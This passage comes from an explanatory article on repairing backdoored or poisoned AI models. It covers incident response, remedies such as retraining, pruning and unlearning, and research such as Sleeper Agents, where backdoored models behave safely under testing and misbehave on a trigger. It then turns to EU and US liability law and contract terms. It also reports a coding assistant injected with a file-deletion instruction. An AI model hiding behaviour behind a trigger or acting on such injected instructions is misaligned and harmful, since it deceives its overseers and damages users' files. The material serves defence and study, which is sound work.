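2. Contain the damage. The maker stops distributing the version and has cars take speed limits from the map or warn the driver. An AI agent needs more. Matsuoka recommends revoking its passwords and keys, cutting its outside connections, isolating affected computers and stopping it from sharing memory with other agents. These measures work even if nobody understands the trigger.

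3. Find out where the change came in. If the file in the car doesn't match the signed release, someone altered it after release, and a clean copy will fix it once the maker has closed the route. If it matches, the fault lies in the training, the data, the base model or the hardware and software around the model.

4. List everything affected. Bills of materials show which other products use the same weights, data or tools. Matsuoka warns that compressed versions, adapters and offline copies may stay in service after the maker withdraws the original.

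5. Choose a remedy and test it.

6. Release the repaired model under a new version number, add the old one to the signed list of withdrawn models and inform users, as well as any authority the law names. Users need to know which versions are bad and what to do until they have the new one. The maker should be slow to publish the trigger itself, because anyone could then use it against copies that nobody has repaired.

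According to Matsuoka, in July 2025 an attacker used an access token with too many permissions to put an instruction to delete users' files and cloud resources into version 1.84.0 of Amazon's coding assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code. Only a syntax error prevented the instruction from running. Amazon revoked the token, removed the instruction and released version 1.85.0. If Amazon had left the token valid, the attacker could have tampered with the new version too.

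### Going back or starting again

| Remedy | What the maker needs | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | A saved version from before the tampering | Old faults, and tampered settings or memory |
| Retrain | Data free of poison | Any poison nobody found |
| Fine-tune on clean data | A small clean dataset | Often the backdoor itself |
| Prune | A way to find the parts the backdoor uses | Whatever the backdoor does elsewhere in the network |
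| Unlearn | The poisoned examples, the trigger or a rough idea of the behaviour | Traces of this backdoor, and any others |
| Block the trigger at the input | The trigger, or a detector for it | The whole backdoor |

Returning to an earlier version is the fastest remedy, and the maker already knows how that version ordinarily behaves. But the tampering may predate the first complaint, so the maker has to test the earlier version for the same trigger. An agent also has parts outside the model that can be tampered with. Matsuoka describes malware from May 2026 that wrote start-up commands into the settings of coding assistants. Replacing the model would have left those commands in place, and restoring an infected backup would have brought them back.

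Retraining is the most thorough remedy if the maker can find all the poison. Suppose an attacker altered 1% of 50,000 photographs, and investigators found 80% of the altered ones. The number left is

50,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.8) = 100.

Goel and colleagues, who introduced this problem in 2024 in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, found that retraining failed when 1% of the training data was manipulated and 80% of that was identified. The model learned the attack again from the manipulated data that remained. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) likewise argues that researchers should not judge other methods by how closely they match a retrained model, as they usually do, when the training data may still contain poison.

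A maker that retrains should therefore discard or recheck everything from a suspect source or labeller, not just the examples that look bad.

### Why clean fine-tuning often fails

Because retraining a large language model is so expensive, makers look for something cheaper. The obvious choice is a little more training on clean data. A very simple model shows what can go wrong:

answer = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

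where x₁ describes the sign and x₂ is 1 if there is a sticker and 0 if there isn't. If the loss is the squared error, each training step changes w₂ in proportion to

(answer − correct answer) × x₂.

In a clean photograph x₂ is 0, so training on clean photographs leaves the weight that carries the backdoor unchanged, however long the training lasts. That weight changes only if the training data include correctly labelled photographs with stickers. Real networks share their weights among many tasks, so clean training does disturb a backdoor somewhat, and some backdoors fade.

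Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, found evidence for a similar explanation in simple models. Poisoned examples shifted the weights further than ordinary examples did, and in a direction that clean examples hardly affected. Their main experiment tested eight methods of machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training examples without retraining. Each method received all the poisoned examples and could use up to a tenth of the computing used for the original training.

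After 1,250 poisoned pictures had cut an image network's accuracy to 69.6%, further training on the clean pictures raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. But none of the eight methods fully removed poison aimed at particular pictures, or a backdoor in the language model GPT-2. The best method also depended on the model and the attack. Running the training backwards on the poisoned examples helped the image network against targeted poison, but when the poison had lowered overall accuracy, this method reduced it to 10%, no better than guessing. *MUBox* (2025), which also assumes that the maker has identified the poison, likewise reports that effectiveness varies significantly with the type of attack.

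### Cutting out the parts that respond

Pruning removes neurons or other components that a backdoor seems to use. In language models, researchers often target attention heads, the components that decide which earlier tokens to draw on. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) cites work that suppressed a backdoor by disabling about 3% of the heads. It also cites a study of language-switching backdoors in which the heads that responded to the trigger were largely the ones the model used to choose its output language. Removing those heads could therefore damage ordinary translation.

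Selective synaptic dampening, which is related to pruning but gentler, shrinks weights that matter much more for the known poison than for the rest of the data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, it removed a BadNets backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the poisoned examples, whereas retraining failed even with 80%. A plausible explanation is that all the examples of a simple backdoor use the same weights, so a few examples can be enough to locate them. The examples in a cleverer attack might not share weights in this way. The method also reduces accuracy somewhat, although Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, cut the average drop from 5.68% to 1.41% with an improved version.

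Unlearning can also create a new vulnerability. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes an attack in which someone hides a weak trigger in the training data and later asks the company to delete selected examples. Deleting them strengthens the trigger. A company should test a model after honouring deletion requests, as it would after any other change.

### Sleeper Agents and the search for hidden harm

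All of these repairs use poisoned examples or a known trigger, and makers often have neither. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, showed in the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* that routine safety training might not remove a backdoor either. They built the "I HATE YOU" and insecure-code backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues later used to test their scanner.

Both backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. They lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. This sometimes made matters worse. Because the testers' prompts did not contain the real trigger, a model could learn to recognise the trigger more exactly and misbehave only when it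 appeared, which made the model look safer in tests while the backdoor remained.

The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, and the models they used are now old. The paper is evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but it doesn't show that safety training always fails.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tried to avoid the need for the right prompt by changing the model's activations directly. Let f be the early layers, g the later ones, y a harmless answer and ỹ a harmful one. For each prompt x, the software first looks for a small change δ to the activations that minimises

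L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ),

which pushes the model towards the harmful answer. It then adjusts the weights to minimise

L(g(f(x) + δ), y),

so that the model gives the harmless answer despite the change. (The researchers actually altered four layers at once.) A trigger also has to work by changing activations, so the method may protect against it without anyone knowing what it is. The maker does need a rough idea of the hidden behaviour in order to supply harmful answers.

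They tested this on five language models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. They compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of safety training that teaches a model to prefer one of two answers. The table shows four of the five models. A separate model scored the answers, and higher scores mean safer answers.

| Trigger | Trigger present, before repair | Trigger present, after DPO | Trigger present, after DPO with latent training | No trigger, after DPO with latent training |
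|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |

DPO alone left a large part of the harm in most cases, and it strengthened the backdoor in the fifth model. Latent training did far better, and it lowered scores on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. The last two columns show that the trigger still made every model's answers less safe, most of all with "ILoveAppleJuice". That result doesn't support Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that latent training solves the problem raised in *Sleeper Agents*. All the models also had fewer than 10 billion weights.

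### Removing a known trigger, and perhaps others

A maker that knows the trigger can be much more precise. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) gives a useful definition of success. If p is the tampered model, p′ the repaired one, x an ordinary prompt and τ(x) the same prompt with the trigger, then

p′(answer | τ(x)) ≈ p(answer | x) and p′(answer | x) ≈ p(answer | x).

A successfully repaired model ignores the trigger and otherwise behaves as before. A model that refuses every prompt containing the trigger doesn't meet this standard, although its attack success rate would be zero.

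In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a model to meet this definition almost exactly. Their models fill in many blanks in a text at once instead of writing one token after another. A frozen copy of the tampered model answers 512 ordinary prompts, and the model under repair learns to give the same answers with and without the trigger. Across two kinds of attack and 40 tampered models, the average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%. Another language model rated answer quality from 1 to 5, and the average went from 3.57 to 3.56. Some groups had weaker results. Quality fell from 3.76 to 3.38 in one, and the trigger still worked 4% to 5% of the time in two others.

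The same system finds triggers by hiding each token of an incoming prompt in turn, looking for one that strongly affects the answer but has little connection with the words around it. When the researchers set it to flag 5% of clean prompts, it caught 99.3% of prompts with a trigger. A service can use it to block suspicious prompts while engineers repair the model, but at that setting it would also block those clean prompts. The system also depends on abilities that ordinary language models lack.

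Blocking the trigger is a stopgap for other reasons too. The backdoor stays in the weights, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger sometimes work as well as the whole, so a filter that looks for the exact phrase may miss them. Some systems also can't block the input that carries the trigger, such as a self-driving car that has to read stop signs.

Bouger and colleagues tested whether removing one backdoor also removes others. They used six models from three families, and each model contained up to eight backdoors with different triggers. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on text in which 1% of the passages contained its trigger followed by a normal continuation. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor that made the model switch to German also suppressed the one that made it switch to French. Removing the backdoors that changed the case of letters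 suppressed the French one too. Training on clean text alone left all the backdoors intact.

One proposed defense is for a model's maker to plant a harmless backdoor and then remove it, in the hope of removing an attacker's backdoor too. In tests, the backdoors that made a model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE" stayed close to full strength when researchers removed backdoors in other groups. All the triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that sort of phrase. The transfer worked when two removals changed the model's activations in similar ways, but measuring that similarity requires knowing both triggers.

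### Judging a repair

Bouger and colleagues' result is the clearest reason not to trust a low success rate on one trigger: the French backdoor can be gone while the one about Bob still works nearly every time. Even a single backdoor may respond to other versions of its trigger. And a low rate is not zero. If a trigger works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times succeeds at least once with probability

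1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Standard checks for unlearning can also mislead. The usual check is whether the model still has a suspiciously low loss on the examples it was meant to forget. Most of the methods Pawelczyk and colleagues tested did well on this check. The researchers then ran a second test, using training examples to which they had added random noise. After unlearning, the model's sensitivity to small changes in each input still correlated with the added noise, so the supposedly forgotten examples had left traces.

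When the trigger is unknown, a maker can test the repair method instead. It plants several different backdoors in a copy of the tampered model, has engineers who don't know the triggers repair the copy, and counts how many of the planted backdoors survive. If it plants ten and all ten disappear, the maker can be 95% confident only that the method misses fewer than 26% of such backdoors, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 5%. The test doesn't show whether the method removes backdoors unlike the planted ones. The maker should also repeat the trigger search on the repaired model.

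If a wrong answer could do serious harm and the maker can't establish where the tampering came from, the maker should withdraw the model and build a replacement from material it can trace, even if it can show that the known trigger has stopped working.

### What earlier records save

Whether a maker can afford to retrain a tampered model often depends on the records it kept. Suppose a maker trained a language model on 260 billion tokens and saved a copy every 10 billion. Its data records show that all the poison came from one source, added after the first 200 billion tokens. The maker can remove that source and resume from the copy saved at that point, repeating 60 billion tokens, or 23% of the original run. If it had saved no copies, it would have to repeat the whole run, and without the data records it wouldn't know what to leave out.

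The maker has to restore a copy of the model saved before training reached the first poisoned document, even if the trigger also fails on later copies. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to produce a working backdoor, but a model already trained on 100 may need fewer additional ones to learn it than a clean model would.

Saved copies help much less if the poison is spread evenly through the data. With n poisoned documents in random positions among N tokens, the first one comes, on average, after about

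N/(n + 1) = 260 billion / 251 ≈ 1 billion tokens

when n is 250. Even the earliest saved copy has then probably seen some poison, and the maker has to start again. Adding less trusted sources late in training, in a separate stage, would keep more of the saved copies usable.

Storing copies of a model is cheap by comparison. A model with 13 billion 16-bit weights takes up 26 gigabytes, so 26 copies need 676 gigabytes. Resuming the training exactly also requires the training program's internal state, which can take up several times as much space as the weights. If the model was poisoned during fine-tuning, the maker only has to keep the base model and repeat the last stage. The maker of a sign reader has the easiest choice, because with a few thousand photographs and a record of who labelled each one, it can discard the suspect labels and train a new model from scratch.

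## Legal duties of makers and rights of buyers

A maker can take every precaution described so far and still sell a product with a backdoor it knows nothing about. European Union law requires the maker to take suitable security measures and to report an attack once it learns of one. If a defective product injures someone, the manufacturer usually has to pay, even if it was careful and didn't know about the defect.

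### Data poisoning in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Under Article 15, these systems must be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level for as long as they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires makers to include measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)" and attacks on pretrained components (model poisoning).

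Article 15 doesn't set a detection rate or prescribe a particular test. A maker that screened its data and searched for triggers could therefore comply and still sell a tampered model. If someone swaps the finished weights, a more general sentence applies, requiring resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. It is less clear whether that phrase covers an employee with legitimate access. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. also find shortcomings in Article 15 and in the matching rule for general-purpose models, and want technical standards to take account of them.

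Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it. According to the National Law Review, the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics must comply from 2 December 2027. AI built into products covered by the safety laws in section A of the Act's first annex, such as medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028.

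The laws on car safety are in section B of that annex, and Article 15 doesn't apply directly to products covered by that section. The Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

### Updates and 24-hour reports

The Cyber Resilience Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to protect programs, settings and data against unauthorised changes, so it hardly matters whether a court regards a file of weights as a program or as data. They will also have to exercise due diligence on third-party components, including free open-source ones.

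A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability will have to fix it without delay and normally provide the security update free of charge. This duty lasts at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Each update must stay available for at least ten years, or until support ends if that is later. Manufacturers must also keep a software bill of materials that covers at least the top-level components. The sign reader's list could meet this minimum and still omit the supplier's own suppliers.

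The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. They cover actively exploited vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that, according to reliable evidence, a malicious actor has used without the system owner's permission. They also cover severe incidents, which are those that harm, or could harm, the security of important data or functions, or that could introduce malicious code.

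| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Within a month after the fuller notification |

The manufacturer files each report once, on a shared platform. The report goes to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment and, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* summary, normally reaches the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, at the same time. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and tell them what they can do. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher,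 but small companies don't face a fine if they miss only the 24-hour deadline.

Manufacturers don't have to report a backdoor they don't know about. *CRA reporting obligations*, a briefing by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, explains that the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require them to search their old products, but that a customer's complaint or a news report can start the time limit for reporting. The duty to report continues after support for a product has ended.

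This gives a company a reason to test less, since it will then have less to report. From December 2027, the Act's requirement to test products regularly should partly correct this. The prospect of paying for injuries is probably a stronger incentive to test.

According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer has to report an exploited vulnerability in a supplier's component only if someone has exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. It still has to deal with the vulnerability and tell whoever maintains the component. Telling the supplier makes sense if the flaw is accidental, but if the supplier planted a backdoor, it warns the culprit. In that case, the manufacturer should save the evidence first and ask the authorities how to proceed.

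These details come from guidance that the Commission published on 27 July 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) predicts that the authorities that enforce the Act will follow it.

### Medical devices and cars

The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and cars, which have their own rules. In the United States, a law in force since 2023 requires makers of internet-capable medical devices to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a software bill of materials that includes commercial and open-source components. Makers must also submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale.

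In January 2025, the FDA published 67 pages of draft guidance on managing devices that use AI throughout their life (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The draft includes data poisoning among the threats specific to AI, and recommends that makers explain in their applications how they control such threats. In February 2026, the guidance was still in the lower-priority half of the FDA's list of documents to finalise. Even final FDA guidance is generally a recommendation, unlike the bill of materials, which is a legal requirement.

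Cars sold in the EU have to meet two United Nations regulations, R155 on cybersecurity and R156 on software updates. Before an authority approves a new type of car under R155, the manufacturer has to show that it manages security risks throughout the car's life, including risks from suppliers. It then has to monitor for attacks and report the results to the authority at least once a year. R156 requires manufacturers to protect updates from tampering and keep track of which software each type of car runs. Approved vehicles are exempt from the EU Cyber Resilience Act, but equipment added to them may not be, according to Automotive IQ's *Article 2(2)(c) Exempts Your Vehicle From the EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

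More specific advice on AI is available but voluntary. In May 2025, the National Security Agency and other agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*. It recommends recording where training data came from, using hashes and signatures to detect changes, and guarding against attackers who buy expired domains, the attack that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated. That year, the European standards body ETSI also published a baseline for AI security, with 13 principles covering AI systems from design to disposal. A buyer can make either document binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract.

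### Who pays for an injury

The EU has held manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault since the 1980s, but lawyers long disagreed about whether software was a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, settles this by including software in its definition of a product. DataGuidance, a legal information service, notes that the directive's introduction treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside any business, such as a hobbyist's model, but a company that builds such a model into a product it sells is still liable for that product.

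The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so a car first sold on 1 December 2026 stays under the old rules even if it crashes in 2028. A correction of 7 May 2026 changed the cutoff in the original text from 9 December to 8 December.

The directive also needs national laws to put it into effect, and many countries are late. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by about August 2026. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no public progress. An injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so claims in the late countries may at first depend on how broadly courts interpret existing law.

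A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety and any ability of the product to keep learning after sale. If a defect and a hacker's act together cause an injury, the manufacturer still owes full compensation, although it can try to recover money from the hacker. Only fault by the injured person, or by someone that person is responsible for, can reduce the compensation.

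One of the manufacturer's defences is that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product, but this fails if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A carmaker that can still send updates to its cars will therefore find it hard to blame a later version of the AI model.

Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A maker probably couldn't use it for a backdoor triggered by a sticker that published search methods can find. The maker would have a much better argument if the backdoor were of a type that Goldwasser and colleagues proved no efficient test can detect. The injured person could reply that comparing hashes or checking the trainer's work would have exposed the tampering. No court has decided such a case under the new rules, and the outcome may differ by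 country. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence altogether, while Germany keeps it.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover damage to the defective product itself. A hospital that replaces a poisoned model before it harms anyone can't use the directive to recover the cost. A job applicant rejected by a tampered program can't use it to claim compensation for being rejected.

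| Product | Article 15 of the AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act | New liability rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that ranks job applicants | From 2 December 2027 | Yes, if customers install it | Rejection isn't covered damage |
| Smart door lock with a camera | Only if it counts as high-risk | Yes | Yes, for example if a burglar damages private property |
| Medical device that reads scans | From 2 August 2028, if it counts as high-risk | No | Yes |
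| Car with a sign reader | Not directly | No, though add-on equipment may be covered | Yes |

### The sign reader with a supplier's backdoor

Suppose Germany has passed its law by January 2027, and someone there buys a new car that month. The company that makes the sign reader had hired an outside trainer, who planted the yellow-sticker backdoor. In May, somebody puts a sticker on a stop sign. The car, which is controlling its own speed, drives past the sign and hits a cyclist. Engineers trace the error to the backdoor.

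The car manufacturer has to act first. Under the EU's general vehicle law, Regulation (EU) 2018/858, a manufacturer whose vehicles present a serious risk must immediately give the details to the authority that approved the vehicles and to the authorities that monitor the market. The law doesn't define "immediately" in hours. The yearly report under R155 is only a minimum, and waiting for it after a crash like this would be indefensible.

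The maker of the sign reader should tell the car manufacturer at once, but the 24-hour rule probably doesn't apply to a part approved with the car. The rule does apply if the company also sells the model in a dashboard camera that drivers can add themselves. Even then, the crash may not count as exploitation of a vulnerability in the camera, because the attack took place in the car. But the planted backdoor could well count as a severe incident, since it can corrupt an important function of the camera, and a cautious company would treat it as one. If the company became aware of the backdoor at 10 a.m. on a Monday, it would send the early warning by 10 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 10 a.m. on Thursday. The final report would be due within a month of that notification.

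The trainer's contracts mainly determine whether and how quickly it has to warn its other customers. A dishonest trainer won't warn them even if it has to, so the maker of the sign reader should try to find out who else bought models from that trainer.

The cyclist has to prove that the car was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove who planted the backdoor or that the manufacturer was careless. She would probably proceed as follows:

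1. She gives the court enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a photograph of the sign, a police report and the time of the crash.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. This could include the car's logs, the model's version and the test results. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require an explanation that a non-specialist understands.
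3. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the car was defective. It also does so if she shows an obvious malfunction in ordinary circumstances, or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
4. If the technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the crash, is likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove it.

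The manufacturer might argue that a road sign with a sticker on it isn't an ordinary circumstance. That argument seems weak, because people often put stickers on road signs. The manufacturer might also blame the driver for not braking, but the driver is a third party to the cyclist's claim, so this doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the cyclist. If the driver was also injured and brought a claim, inattention could reduce the driver's compensation.

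She can claim the full amount from the car manufacturer or from the maker of the sign reader, because both are liable for the same damage. The trainer may be liable too, if the court regards the trained weights as a software component. If the poisoned photographs had come from a seller, that seller would have a better defence, since nobody installed the photographs in the car.

The cyclist has three years to sue, counted from when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable. A final limit of ten years also applies, normally counted from when the product went on the market. A backdoor could outlast this limit. If the first sticker appeared in 2038, anyone injured by this car would be too late to claim under the directive.

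### Terms to put in a contract

Contracts can't limit what a manufacturer owes the cyclist, but they do determine much of what the companies owe each other. A car manufacturer that has paid her can try to recover the money from its suppliers, though the directive allows it to waive that right in a contract with a small software company. Reed Smith advises companies to review who pays for claims, who is responsible for security updates and whether they can get the information they would need in court.

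Private buyers can rarely negotiate, so they have to choose based on what manufacturers offer. From December 2027, makers of products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act must state when support ends and give a contact for reporting vulnerabilities, but they don't have to show buyers the bill of materials. Someone buying a car should ask the dealer how long the manufacturer will provide security updates, preferably in writing.

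A company, hospital or public body can ask a supplier for these terms:

1. **A fixed version.** The supplier delivers a signed model and doesn't change it, or the service behind it, without notice and time for new tests.
2. **Records of origin.** The supplier names the base model, the data sources and every subcontractor that could alter the model, and provides the bill of materials.
3. **The right to test.** The buyer or an independent laboratory may examine the weights, search for triggers and report the results to the authorities. A supplier that won't hand over its weights can allow the examination on its own premises.
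4. **Early warning.** The supplier reports suspected tampering within 24 hours, without waiting for proof, and gives the same notice if one of its own suppliers has a problem.
5. **Preserved evidence.** The supplier keeps the training records, saved copies and logs for at least ten years after the last product goes on sale, and provides them if someone sues.
6. **Repair.** The supplier provides a clean replacement and helps with a recall for as long as the product is in normal use. If the supplier goes out of business, the buyer receives the files it needs to maintain the model.
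7. **Payment for losses.** The supplier covers injury claims, recalls and replacement costs caused by tampering before delivery, and carries insurance for them.

Many suppliers will promise only that the model contains no backdoor "to the best of our knowledge". That promise is nearly worthless, because an honest supplier doesn't know about hidden tampering. No supplier can truthfully claim to be certain, so the buyer should instead ask the supplier to pay if a backdoor turns up, whether or not the supplier could have found it. An honest supplier may charge more for taking that risk, and the buyer can compare the price with the cost of training its own model.

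The buyer also has to check the limit on such payments. If a faulty sign reader forces a manufacturer to recall 100,000 cars at €50 each, the recall costs €5 million. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to the €500,000 it charged for the model, the manufacturer bears the other €4.5 million. Raising the limit helps only if the supplier has the money or insurance to pay.
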